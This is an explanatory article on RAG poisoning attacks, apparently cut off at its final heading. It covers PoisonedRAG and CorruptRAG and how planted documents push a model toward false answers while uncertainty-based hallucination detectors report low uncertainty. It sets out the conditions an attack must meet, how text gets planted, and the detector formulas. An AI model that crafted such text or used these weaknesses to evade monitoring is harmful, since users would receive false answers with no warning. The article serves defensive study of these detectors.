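# Can poisoned documents fool uncertainty-based hallucination detectors in retrieval systems?

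## Retrieval systems, hallucination detectors and poisoned documents

In a retrieval system, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using documents that a search component fetches. Companies build these systems so that the model can use recent facts or private files that were not in its training data, and so that it makes fewer false or unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Some hallucinations still occur. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score meant to show whether it is wrong or unsupported. Many detectors base this score on the model's own uncertainty. They treat an answer as suspect if the model gave low probability to the words it produced or gives different answers on repeated tries. But the retrieved documents also affect the model's uncertainty, and in many systems outsiders can write some of those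 documents.

Suppose a user asks a retrieval system, "Who wrote the theme song for Mission: Impossible?" The correct answer is Lalo Schifrin. The search component returns five documents. Three are ordinary encyclopedia passages, and an attacker wrote and planted the other two, which both name John Williams. The model answers "John Williams". A detector then computes an uncertainty score between 0 and 1 and warns the user if it is above 0.55. The score is 0.05, so the user receives the false answer without a warning.

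The 0.05 is invented, but the rest stays close to published experiments. The question and the false answer come from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), whose attack made GPT-4 give exactly this reply. The mix of three honest documents and two planted ones comes from *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was on average more confident in its poisoned answers than in its clean ones.

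### From the question to the answer

The retriever turns the question and every document in the collection into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. It ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the question's vector, and the system adds the top few (commonly five in experiments) to the model's prompt beside the question. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step.

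```
question → retriever → documents → model → answer
                                     ↑
                     an uncertainty detector reads its score here
```

The documents are already part of the input when the detector scores an answer, so the score measures how predictable the answer is given the question and these particular documents. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) likewise describes uncertainty as a property of an answer under a given context and model. Two passages that name John Williams can make "John Williams" easy to predict, and the token probabilities don't show who wrote the passages.

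### Faithful answers and factual answers

People use "hallucination" for two different faults. An answer is faithful if the retrieved documents support it, and factual if it is true. The two properties can come apart in either direction:

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the documents | "Lalo Schifrin", when a retrieved passage names him | "John Williams", when planted passages name him: the poisoned answer |
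| Not supported by the documents | "Lalo Schifrin", from the model's memory, when no passage names a composer | "Henry Mancini", when no passage names him |

The poisoned answer is false but faithful to the planted text. If one of the three honest passages names Schifrin, the documents also conflict, and either answer has some support in the prompt. Documents can conflict without an attacker too. *Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a question about how many countries belong to OPEC. The retriever returned a 2017 passage with the figure 14 and a 2018 passage with the figure 15, so either answer is faithful to one of the passages.

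*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) turns the distinction into a formula for the chance that a claim is true:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true, given faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true, given unfaithful)

A hypothetical example shows how poisoning distorts the estimate. Suppose a checker gives a 95% chance that "John Williams wrote it" is faithful to the documents, and that in a clean collection 90% of faithful claims and 30% of unfaithful claims are true. The estimated probability that the claim is true is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87. But claims that are faithful to a planted falsehood are never true, so for them the 90% should be zero, which lowers the estimate to 0.015. The original estimate is therefore far too high even if the checker is right about faithfulness.

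### What a poisoned document has to do

Zou and colleagues set out two conditions for a planted text. The retrieval condition is that the retriever ranks the text among the top few for the chosen question. The generation condition is that the model produces the target answer, the false answer the attacker wants, when the text is in its prompt. A text can easily meet one condition and fail the other, so the attack joins a piece that resembles the question with a piece that asserts the target answer.

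They tested the two pieces separately and together on Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions that people typed into Google. Planted texts with only the question-like piece filled every retrieved place but produced the target answer for 3% of questions. Texts with only the assertion took about half of the retrieved places and produced the target answer for 69%. Texts with both pieces produced it for 97%.

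The paper's best-known result is an attack success rate of 97%, meaning that the system gave the attacker's target answer to 97% of the attacked questions. The attacker planted five texts for each of 100 target questions in a collection of 2,681,468 clean texts. The model was PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and the rate was the same with GPT-4.

The 97% success rate comes from a test in which the attacker planted five texts and the retriever fetched five, so on average 96% of what the model read was the attacker's work. When Zou and colleagues fixed the number of planted texts among the five, the success rate was 48% with one, 76% with two (the mix in the opening example) and 90% with four. Their generous scoring rule counted any reply that contained the target answer, including some in which GPT-4 wrote that the false claim held "in an alternate universe" and then gave the correct answer.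 When the researchers read GPT-4's replies themselves, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

Later measurements vary a lot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber the texts with the correct answer. That seems too strong given the 48% success rate with a single planted text, but their own count helps to explain this figure. In a sample of 50 questions, most had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five, so one or two planted texts may already be half of the relevant evidence. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question and presents the correct answer as out of date. On Natural Questions, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) measured success rates of 88–89% for the two versions of CorruptRAG and 62–64%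 for PoisonedRAG. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) reports that PoisonedRAG depends on copying the exact question. When the attacker has only a similar question, the attack still works to some extent on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need several documents, but fails on Natural Questions.

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 921 Natural Questions items, with a single planted text for each. In a plain retrieval system that reads ten passages, a version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 83.0% of questions. An ordinary false passage, which was not tuned for the retriever and did not attack the credibility of other sources, succeeded on 32.8%. Korn attributes about 18 points of the 50-point gap to the retriever fetching the tuned text more often and about 32 points to the text's wording, so both of PoisonedRAG's conditions still matter.

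The attack's success rate also depends on the system around the model. When Korn let the same GPT-5-mini control its own searches, the rate fell to 45.9%. In a recursive design, where the model writes code to search through some 2,600 passages, it fell to 27.0%, although Korn could not tell whether this was because the model reasoned better or because the one false text was lost among thousands of unpoisoned ones.

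### Who can plant text

These attackers need little access. Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot read the document collection or query the language model. They also consider a stronger attacker who knows the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a company uses a public retriever. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the correct answer, which is usually easy to find out.

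The attacker does need a way to get text into the collection. On the open web, publishing a page is enough. Wikipedia and Reddit accept text from almost anyone, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Inside a company, an employee or an intruder can add a file to a shared folder or tamper with a source that feeds the collection. If an assistant searches a mailbox, anyone who knows the address can add text by sending an email.

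In 2026, a BBC reporter tested whether he could plant a false claim in AI answers by publishing it on the open web. According to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, he spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own site that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day, Google's AI search answers and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Gizmodo later found that Google's AI answers had stopped repeating it. The speed suggests that the systems found the page through search, since retraining a model takes far longer. The question was an easy target because no honest page addressed it, and the test did not measure how confident any of the systems were.

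### Two directions of manipulation

An attacker can try to defeat an uncertainty detector by pushing its score up or down. The first option is to create false confidence, where a wrong answer gets a low uncertainty score, as in the Mission: Impossible example. An attacker may do this without knowing that a detector exists, because a text that reliably leads the model to the target answer also tends to raise that answer's probability.

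An attacker can also make a right answer look doubtful. The planted text leaves the answer unchanged but raises its uncertainty score until the detector flags it. The system may then withhold a correct answer or send it to a human reviewer, and if this happens often enough, people will start to ignore the warnings. The 2025 benchmark covers a related class, denial-of-service attacks, in which planted text stops the system from giving a useful answer at all. In Korn's results, one system gave each retrieved document to a separate copy of the model and had the copies debate. It hedged between answers on 29.6% of questions with clean documents and on 52.2% under attack. This is only indirect evidence of the effect, because hedging in the text of an answer is different from a high uncertainty score.

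### Kinds of detector, and how to grade them

The detectors in this field differ mainly in what they measure:

- Token-probability scores use the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer.
- Consistency-based detectors sample several answers and measure how far they agree; semantic entropy, the best-known example, first groups the answers that mean the same thing.
- Self-report methods ask the model how sure it is.
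- Internal-state detectors use the model's activations or attention, often through a probe, which is a small classifier trained on those activations.
- Document-checking detectors compare the answer with the retrieved text and flag whatever the text does not support.

Token probabilities, agreement between samples and self-reports are all uncertainty scores. The other two families rely on different evidence and may fail under different attacks.

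Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher score than a random correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose four correct answers score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.50, and three wrong answers score 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. The wrong answer has the higher score in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

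A deployed detector also needs an operating threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. At a threshold of 0.55, this detector catches two of the three wrong answers and raises no false alarms. At 0.25, it catches all three but raises one false alarm. The poisoned answer from the opening example, with its score of 0.05, scores below all four correct answers, so adding it to the set lowers the AUROC to 11/16, or about 0.69. Neither threshold catches it, and any threshold low enough to catch it would raise an alarm on every answer. If all the wrong answers were poisoned and scored 0.05, the AUROC would be 0, because every wrong answer would score below every correct one.

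Even without an attack, a detector with a high AUROC can miss most bad answers when few false alarms are allowed. Ansari and Agrahari tested perplexity, a token-probability score, on four open models of about 4 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.91 in all eight combinations. But when the threshold was set so that at least 95% of alarms were correct, the detector caught a median of only 37% of the bad answers. They counted an answer as bad if the retrieved text did not support it, so "John Williams" would count as a good answer because two of the retrieved documents support it.

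## How uncertainty scores are computed

In the formulas below, s is the model's answer, s_i is its i-th token, and x is the prompt, which in a retrieval system contains the question and the retrieved documents. P(s_i | s_<i, x) is the probability the model assigns to token s_i given the prompt and the preceding tokens, s_<i.

### Scores from a single answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. A longer answer has more factors and usually a lower probability. To correct for this, most detectors divide the sum by the number of tokens N:

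mean log-probability = (1/N) × Σ log P(s_i | s_<i, x)

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability of the answer's tokens. Suppose a model answers "It was Lalo Schifrin" in four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The answer's probability is 0.36, its mean log-probability is −0.252 and its perplexity is 1.29. If the model were certain of every token, the perplexity would be 1. The model already computes these probabilities to generate the answer, so the score takes almost no extra computation, but the operator needs access to them.

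Dividing by N amounts to assuming that long and short answers are equally uncertain on average. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* because it works fairly well in practice, but they concede that it has little theoretical justification. Dividing by N also means that adding predictable words lowers the uncertainty score, even if one word remains doubtful. If the model pads the same answer with six more tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the perplexity falls to 1.11 although the model is no surer of the name. A simple alternative is the lowest token probability, which *CoT-UQ* (2025) includes among its baselines. It is 0.5 for both the short and the padded answer.

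TokenSAR, a score from *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023), deals with padding by giving each token a relevance weight R_i. The weights sum to 1:

TokenSAR = −Σ R_i × log P(s_i | s_<i, x)

The score is 0.340 with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 on the four tokens of "It was Lalo Schifrin", compared with 0.252 when all tokens count equally. Meaning-Aware Response Scoring (MARS) raises each token probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The logarithm of this product is again a weighted sum, so MARS differs from TokenSAR mainly in how it sets the weights. According to *LUMOS* (2026), MARS removes parts of the answer and uses a small language model to measure how much the meaning changes. *MARS* (2024) reports better error detection with little extra computation, but its tests covered only closed-book questions, where the model answers without documents.

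### Entropy over sampled answers

A single answer doesn't reveal what else the model might have written. Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible answers. No one can list all of them, so a detector samples B answers r_1 to r_B and averages:

predictive entropy ≈ −(1/B) × Σ log P(r_b | x)

Entropy can overstate a model's uncertainty because it counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) illustrate this in *Semantic Uncertainty* with a question about the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. Counting the two Paris answers as one lowers it to 0.33.

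Semantic entropy builds this grouping into the score. The detector samples several answers and asks a second model, for pairs of answers, whether each implies the other in the context of the question. If both implications hold, the two answers go into the same group, or cluster. The detector then computes the entropy over the clusters c:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c | x) × log P(c | x)

Detectors commonly estimate P(c | x) in one of two ways. They can add up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster and rescale the totals to sum to 1. Or they can count samples, so that a cluster with six of ten samples gets 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues had to count samples for GPT-4, because its token probabilities were not available at the time, and found that counting performed about as well as the first method.

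Suppose a model answers the Mission: Impossible question ten times without documents. It gives Lalo Schifrin six times, John Williams three times and Henry Mancini once.

| Meaning | Samples | Share p | −ln p | p × −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schifrin | 6 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.3065 |
| Williams | 3 | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.3612 |
| Mancini | 1 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.2303 |
| Semantic entropy | | | | 0.898 |

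Scores are measured in nats because the calculation uses natural logarithms. With ten samples, the counting version ranges from 0, when all the answers mean the same thing, to 2.303, when all ten differ in meaning.

The uncertainty score depends on how the clustering model groups the answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found that their clustering model was right about 93% of the time on one question set and 96% on another. In a failure case from Farquhar and colleagues, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B was asked when a television service launched, and it sometimes gave the exact date and sometimes only the year. The clustering put these in separate groups, so a correct answer looked uncertain.

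Small samples cause errors too. If a model gives a second meaning 10% of the time, ten samples will miss it in about 35% of cases (0.9^10), and the detector will report an entropy of zero when the true value is 0.33.

Generating the extra answers takes most of the computation. Checking every pair among ten answers would mean 45 comparisons, each in both directions, but the detector can compare each new answer with just one member of every existing cluster. In the example, 12 pairs are enough if the clusters appear in the order Schifrin, Williams, Mancini. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) instead reduces the number of answers sampled. Its estimator starts with a prior distribution over the number of meanings and samples more answers for harder questions. It matched the original method's detection quality with 59% of the samples.

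Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets and six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning. The researchers withheld the context passages that came with some of the question sets because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. The results therefore show that the score works when a model answers from memory, but not how well it works in a retrieval system.

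### A different estimator with the same name

Published semantic entropies don't all come from the formula above. Kuhn and colleagues estimate it with an average over the clusters:

semantic entropy ≈ −(1/K) × Σ log P(c | x)

Here K is the number of clusters. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) defines the score the same way. Because every cluster has equal weight in this average, the single Mancini answer counts as much as the six Schifrin answers, and the example's score is 1.34 instead of 0.898.

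The gap grows further if the cluster probabilities aren't rescaled to sum to 1. Ten sampled sentences may cover only a small part of what the model could have written. Suppose the distinct sentences in the three clusters have total probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Their proportions are still 6 to 3 to 1, so the rescaled entropy remains 0.898, but the averaged estimator now gives 3.64.

Published values of 3 to 6 therefore can't be compared with the 0.898 in the example. With the counting formula, a score of 3 requires at least 21 different meanings, and a score of 6 requires more than 400. The two estimators also give different scores when all the answers agree. If all ten samples have the same meaning and their distinct wordings have a total probability of 0.10, the rescaled entropy is 0 but the averaged estimator gives 2.30.

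### Graph measures of agreement

Semantic entropy requires a yes-or-no decision on whether two answers mean the same thing. The measures in *Generating with Confidence* (2023) allow partial agreement. They treat the B sampled answers as points in a graph and give each pair a similarity w_ij between 0 and 1, usually from a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. They need only the text of the answers, so they also work when the model's probabilities are unavailable.

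The degree of a sample is the sum of its similarities to all samples, including itself. The degree score is the average dissimilarity over all ordered pairs:

U_degree = 1 − (1/B²) × Σ w_ij

If the similarity is 1 within a meaning and 0 between meanings, the example has 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 agreeing pairs out of 100, and the score is 0.54.

The sum-of-eigenvalues score estimates how many separate groups the graph contains. It starts from the normalised graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the points are connected:

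L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

U_eigenvalues = Σ max(0, 1 − λ_k)

W holds the similarities, D is a diagonal matrix of the degrees, I is the identity matrix, and the λ_k are the eigenvalues of L. When the groups are completely separate, L has one eigenvalue of 0 for each group and the others are 1, so the example scores 3, the number of meanings. Partial similarities give a fractional count.

Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors with the k smallest eigenvalues of the same matrix. They give each sample k coordinates, which place similar answers close together. The score is the square root of the summed squared distances between the samples and their average position. With k = 3, the example's score is √2, or about 1.41.

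| Score | Samples split 6, 3, 1 | Ten samples with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.898 | 0 |
| Degree | 0.54 | 0 |
| Sum of eigenvalues | 3 | 1 |
| Eccentricity | 1.41 | 0 |

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes two more scores built on the same graph. Kernel language entropy computes an entropy from the graph's eigenvalues, and LUQ averages the implication scores between pairs of answers. All of these scores estimate uncertainty from disagreement between samples, so they are lowest when all the samples agree completely.

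### Asking the model about its answer

P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "True" when a second prompt asks whether its answer is correct. Anthropic researchers proposed it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and found that it works better if the model first sees many of its own sampled answers. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the prompt lists the sampled answers, repeats the most probable one and offers the options "(a) True" and "(b) False". The uncertainty score is 1 minus the probability of "a". Including up to 20 solved examples in the prompt improves the result, but someone has to supply their correct labels.

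Stated confidence is a number the model writes to rate how sure it is of its answer. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) uses a scale from 0 to 1, while other researchers use 1 to 10. This method works with any chatbot and takes only a few extra tokens. But the model generates the number as text, so it need not match the probabilities the model assigned to the answer.

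The scores compare as follows in what they require:

| Score | Access to the model | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability, perplexity | Probabilities of the written tokens | Almost none |
| TokenSAR, MARS | Probabilities of the written tokens | A small model to weight the tokens |
| Predictive entropy | Probabilities of the written tokens | Several more answers |
| Semantic entropy, by probability | Probabilities of the written tokens | Often ten answers, plus comparisons of meaning |
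| Semantic entropy, by counting | Text only | Often ten answers, plus comparisons of meaning |
| Graph measures | Text only | Several answers, plus a similarity for every pair |
| P(True) | Probability of one token | One more prompt, plus any answers it lists |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One short reply |

### Every score depends on the documents

In the notation of Soudani and colleagues, retrieval changes the input from a question q to a question with context, (q, c), but the formula for the score stays the same. If a model assigns "John Williams" a probability of 0.2 given only the question and 0.95 given the question and two planted passages, the negative log-probability falls from 1.61 to 0.05. Both numbers correctly measure how certain the model is, given the prompt used in each case.

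The graph formulas contain no x, but their scores still depend on it, because the model generates each sample with the documents in its prompt. When ten answers are sampled from one prompt, only the random choice of words varies, and the evidence stays the same. If the documents strongly favour one false answer, agreement among the samples doesn't independently confirm it. The model that compares meanings can't correct for this either, since it normally receives only the question and the answers.

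With P(True) and stated confidence, the designer has to decide whether to keep the documents in the second prompt. If they are kept, the model judges the answer using the same evidence that produced it, whereas removing them makes it rely on what it learned in training, which may lack the facts that retrieval was meant to supply. Removing them may also protect less than it seems to when the prompt lists sampled answers, because if all ten name John Williams, the planted claim is back in the prompt.

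### Consistent errors without an attacker

A model can also repeat a false answer because it learned a common misconception in training. If all ten samples give that answer, its share is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. A correct answer that the model repeats ten times gets the same score, so no threshold can separate the two.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right mutation of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. The researchers state that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. They also argue that confabulations must make up a large part of ordinary mistakes, because semantic entropy outperformed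 a trained classifier that could in principle detect other kinds of error too. That is reasonable for the questions they tested, but their results provide little evidence about a collection where someone has planted the same falsehood several times.

Semantic entropy can be a weak signal of error on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers per question and found a mean semantic entropy of 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. The two groups overlapped so much that the AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was only 0.58. The paper doesn't name the model behind these means, but the AUC matches its result for Qwen2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The AUC for GPT-2, GPT-2-Medium and Mistral-7B was between 0.55 and 0.60.

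Other scores did not clearly do better. The entropy of the next-token probabilities gave 0.52 for Qwen2-7B. P(True) gave 0.64 in the paper's main comparison, but 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, in a separate run with the instruction-tuned version of the model. A faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the 0.48, because P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets in the same run. TruthfulQA's questions are selected to provoke confident mistakes, so the low values shouldn't be read as typical of everyday use.

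However, models also make consistent errors on ordinary questions. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined questions where every sampled answer had the same meaning. On some question sets, nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. The paper's precision figures imply error rates for Qwen3-8B of about 44% on a Chinese question set and 25% on TriviaQA, an English trivia set.

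Ma and colleagues trace the problem to how a model produces probabilities. The model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. This conversion preserves the differences between the logits but discards their overall level. For two possible tokens, logits of 12 and 8 give the first token a probability of 0.982, and so do logits of 22 and 18. Ma and colleagues argue that the discarded level carries information, because earlier work found higher logits on inputs that resemble a model's training data.

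Their remedy, Semantic Energy, samples and groups answers as before but replaces probabilities with negative logits. For a cluster C,

U(C) = (1/n) × Σ_(answers in C) (1/T) × Σ_t −z_t

where n is the number of sampled answers, T is the number of tokens in an answer and z_t is the logit of its t-th token. When all the samples fall into one cluster, the score is simply the average negative logit, so two unanimous questions can get different values. In the example with two tokens, the scores would be −12 and −22, and the second answer would count as more certain.

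| Model | Question set | Semantic entropy, unanimous answers (AUROC) | Semantic Energy, unanimous answers (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese set | 0.50 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.50 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese set | 0.50 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 0.50 | 0.658 |

Semantic Energy thus provides some signal where semantic entropy provides none, but an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 is still low. Across all questions, including those where the samples disagreed, it raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06. It also requires raw logits, so it can't be used through an interface that returns only token probabilities.

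Semantic Energy also has a theoretical gap, because it relies on the overall level of a model's logits, which standard training doesn't directly fix. Training scores a model on its probabilities, and adding the same number to every logit leaves these unchanged. The link between high logits and familiar material therefore needs to be checked for each model. Ma and colleagues tested Semantic Energy on questions without retrieved documents, where a low logit may indicate that the model knows little about the subject. When a planted passage states the false answer, the model can copy it from the prompt, and its logit could be high even if the subject was rare in training.

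## How retrieved text lowers uncertainty even when it does not help

Adding a document to the prompt usually lowers a model's measured uncertainty about its answer, even if nobody has tampered with the collection. Some of this drop is desirable, because a good passage should reduce uncertainty. But many uncertainty scores also fall when the passage is irrelevant, or when retrieval turns a right answer into a wrong one.

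### The same questions with and without documents

Soudani and colleagues asked two open models, Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, the same questions with and without documents. They took about 3,000 questions each from TriviaQA, NQ-open (an open version of Natural Questions), and PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the scores, and graded the model's most likely answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

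The documents came from three retrievers: BM25, which matches keywords, Contriever, which compares vectors, and BM25 with a second model that reorders its results. The researchers also tested a passage known to contain the answer and an irrelevant passage drawn at random from the collection. These are the average scores on PopQA:

| Document in the prompt | Llama2: semantic entropy | Llama2: sum of eigenvalues | Mistral: semantic entropy | Mistral: sum of eigenvalues |
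|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.86 | 4.25 | 5.66 | 4.18 |
| Random, irrelevant | 4.37 | 2.28 | 3.73 | 1.08 |
| BM25 | 3.45 | 1.42 | 3.68 | 1.16 |
| Contriever | 3.30 | 1.31 | 3.53 | 1.17 |
| BM25, reordered | 3.13 | 1.18 | 3.41 | 1.11 |
| Contains the answer | 3.19 | 1.17 | 3.26 | 1.08 |

(The semantic entropies come from the estimator that averages over clusters.)

The irrelevant document lowered all four averages. For Mistral, the sum of eigenvalues, a rough count of the meanings among the samples, averaged 1.08 both with a random passage and with the passage that contained the answer.

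Soudani and colleagues' results include exceptions to their conclusion that any context lowers uncertainty. On TriviaQA, a random document raised Llama2's semantic entropy from 4.39 to 4.48 and its predictive entropy from 1.14 to 1.42. The conclusion holds better for the three graph measures, whose averages fell for both models on all three question sets.

The prompt with a document also included an instruction to answer in at most ten tokens, while the prompt without a document set no limit. Shorter answers leave less room for variation, so part of the drop in uncertainty may come from this instruction. The comparison between random and relevant passages doesn't have this problem.

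### When an irrelevant document leaves the answer unchanged

The result differed when the model gave the same answer with and without the random document. In those cases, Llama2's semantic entropy rose slightly on all three sets, from 3.90 to 4.32 on PopQA, from 5.25 to 5.47 on NQ-open and from 3.86 to 4.16 on TriviaQA. For Mistral, all seven scores rose on TriviaQA, none changed significantly on PopQA, and semantic entropy fell on NQ-open.

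Llama2's average uncertainty over all PopQA questions fell, but its average over questions with an unchanged answer rose, so the overall fall must come from questions where the random document changed the answer. Soudani and colleagues don't report the new answers. Some may have been refusals, which get a low uncertainty score from a consistency-based detector if all ten samples are refusals.

Newer models do refuse often in this situation. Yeh and Li (2026) tested Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B with one document per question in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*. When the document was random, the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B, which was further trained to follow users' requests, declined to answer 97.6% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer without a document. The base version, without that training, declined only 3.8%.

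A retriever more often returns passages that resemble the question but lack the answer. When Yeh and Li gave the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B such a passage, it declined to answer 62% of the questions it could answer unaided, got 30% wrong and answered 8.5% correctly. They didn't sample repeated answers, so their results don't show how a consistency-based detector would score these replies. They did find that relevant documents raised the log-likelihood of the model's responses on questions it could already answer, so at least this part of the pattern extends to models larger than the ones Soudani and colleagues used.

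Irrelevant text can also make a system less certain. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in retrieval systems, added ten random documents to the ten that each system had already retrieved. On two of three tasks, accuracy and certainty fell sharply for most systems. On the third, where the underlying model already did well without retrieval, the extra documents made little difference. This doesn't contradict the PopQA averages, because *URAG* added random documents to prompts that already held retrieved ones, whereas Soudani and colleagues added a single document to a prompt that had none.

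### Five axioms for a good score

Soudani and colleagues set out five axioms for how an uncertainty score should change when a system adds documents. They assume the documents are true and don't contradict one another. In their main test, they used the reference answers to decide which questions each axiom applied to. The table gives the results for Llama2 on PopQA, with documents from Contriever in the first four rows and a random document in the last. A case passes if the score moves in the required direction.

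| Effect of the document on the answer | The score should | Average semantic entropy, before → after | Cases that pass, semantic entropy | Cases that pass, sum of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A right answer stays the same | Fall | 3.79 → 3.16 | 72% | 55% |
| 2. A wrong answer stays the same | Rise | 4.10 → 3.38 | 32% | 7% |
| 3. A wrong answer becomes right | Fall | 5.09 → 3.01 | 94% | 93% |
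| 4. A right answer becomes wrong | Rise | 4.19 → 3.41 | 29% | 21% |
| 5. The answer stays the same and the document is irrelevant | Stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 | – | – |

With Contriever's documents, both scores mostly fell, whether they should have fallen or risen. A score that drops whenever the prompt contains a retrieved passage would produce much the same pattern. The 55% may be low because the sum of eigenvalues is already at its minimum when all the samples agree without a document, so it cannot fall further.

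The fourth axiom matters most for detecting errors, because it covers cases where retrieval turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model correctly names Old Trafford as Manchester United's stadium but changes its answer to Wembley Stadium after reading a document. A useful uncertainty score should be higher for the second answer. In the PopQA test, semantic entropy instead fell from 4.192 to 3.409 on average, and the sum of eigenvalues fell from 2.557 to 1.412.

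The paper's percentages work out to 131 questions in this group, of which 38 passed for semantic entropy and 27 for the sum of eigenvalues. By the same calculation, retrieval turned 523 wrong answers into right ones, so it helped far more often than it did harm. In about 1,900 of the 3,000 questions, most of the remaining cases, the model replaced one wrong answer with another. None of the axioms covers that change, as Soudani and colleagues partly acknowledge.

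Some of the 131 answers behind the 29% may not be real errors, because exact matching can count a correct answer as wrong when its wording differs from the reference. The 29% also comes from PopQA, the least favourable of the three question sets. On TriviaQA, Llama2's predictive entropy rose from 0.89 to 1.36 when a right answer became wrong, and it passed in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for semantic entropy. The paper's conclusion that existing scores "completely fail" the second and fourth axioms is therefore too strong, although they clearly fail on PopQA for both models.

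The model's errors do not seem to come only from misleading documents that no score could have detected. When the prompt held a passage known to contain the right answer, Llama2 still sometimes moved from a right answer to a wrong one on PopQA, and its semantic entropy in those cases fell from 4.83 to 3.69. Exact matching may have marked some right answers wrong here too, perhaps more often, since a model that reads the correct passage may only have changed its wording.

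### What the fall does to a detector

A score that fails the fourth axiom can still help detect wrong answers. A deployed detector uses only the score computed with the documents, and if every score fell by the same amount, the ranking of answers and the AUROC would stay the same. With Contriever on PopQA, Llama2's average semantic entropy was 3.41 for answers that retrieval had spoiled and 3.01 for answers it had corrected, so the wrong answers still looked slightly less certain.

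The signal is weak, though. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.64 for that combination. The AUROC with Contriever ranged from 0.62 to 0.79 across both models, all three question sets and four of the scores. Soudani and colleagues found that retrieval often lowered the AUROC, except when the passage contained the answer. They propose a correction formula that also compares the answer with the documents.

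Adding retrieved documents disrupts a fixed threshold more than it disrupts the ranking of answers by uncertainty. Suppose an operator chose a threshold of 4.0 by testing Llama2 on PopQA without documents. In three of the first four groups in the table, the average answer would trigger an alarm. With Contriever's documents, the average uncertainty in all four groups is below 3.5, so the same threshold would miss most of the wrong answers it used to catch. An operator who adds retrieval therefore has to reset the threshold using answers generated with documents.

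### How copying affects entropy

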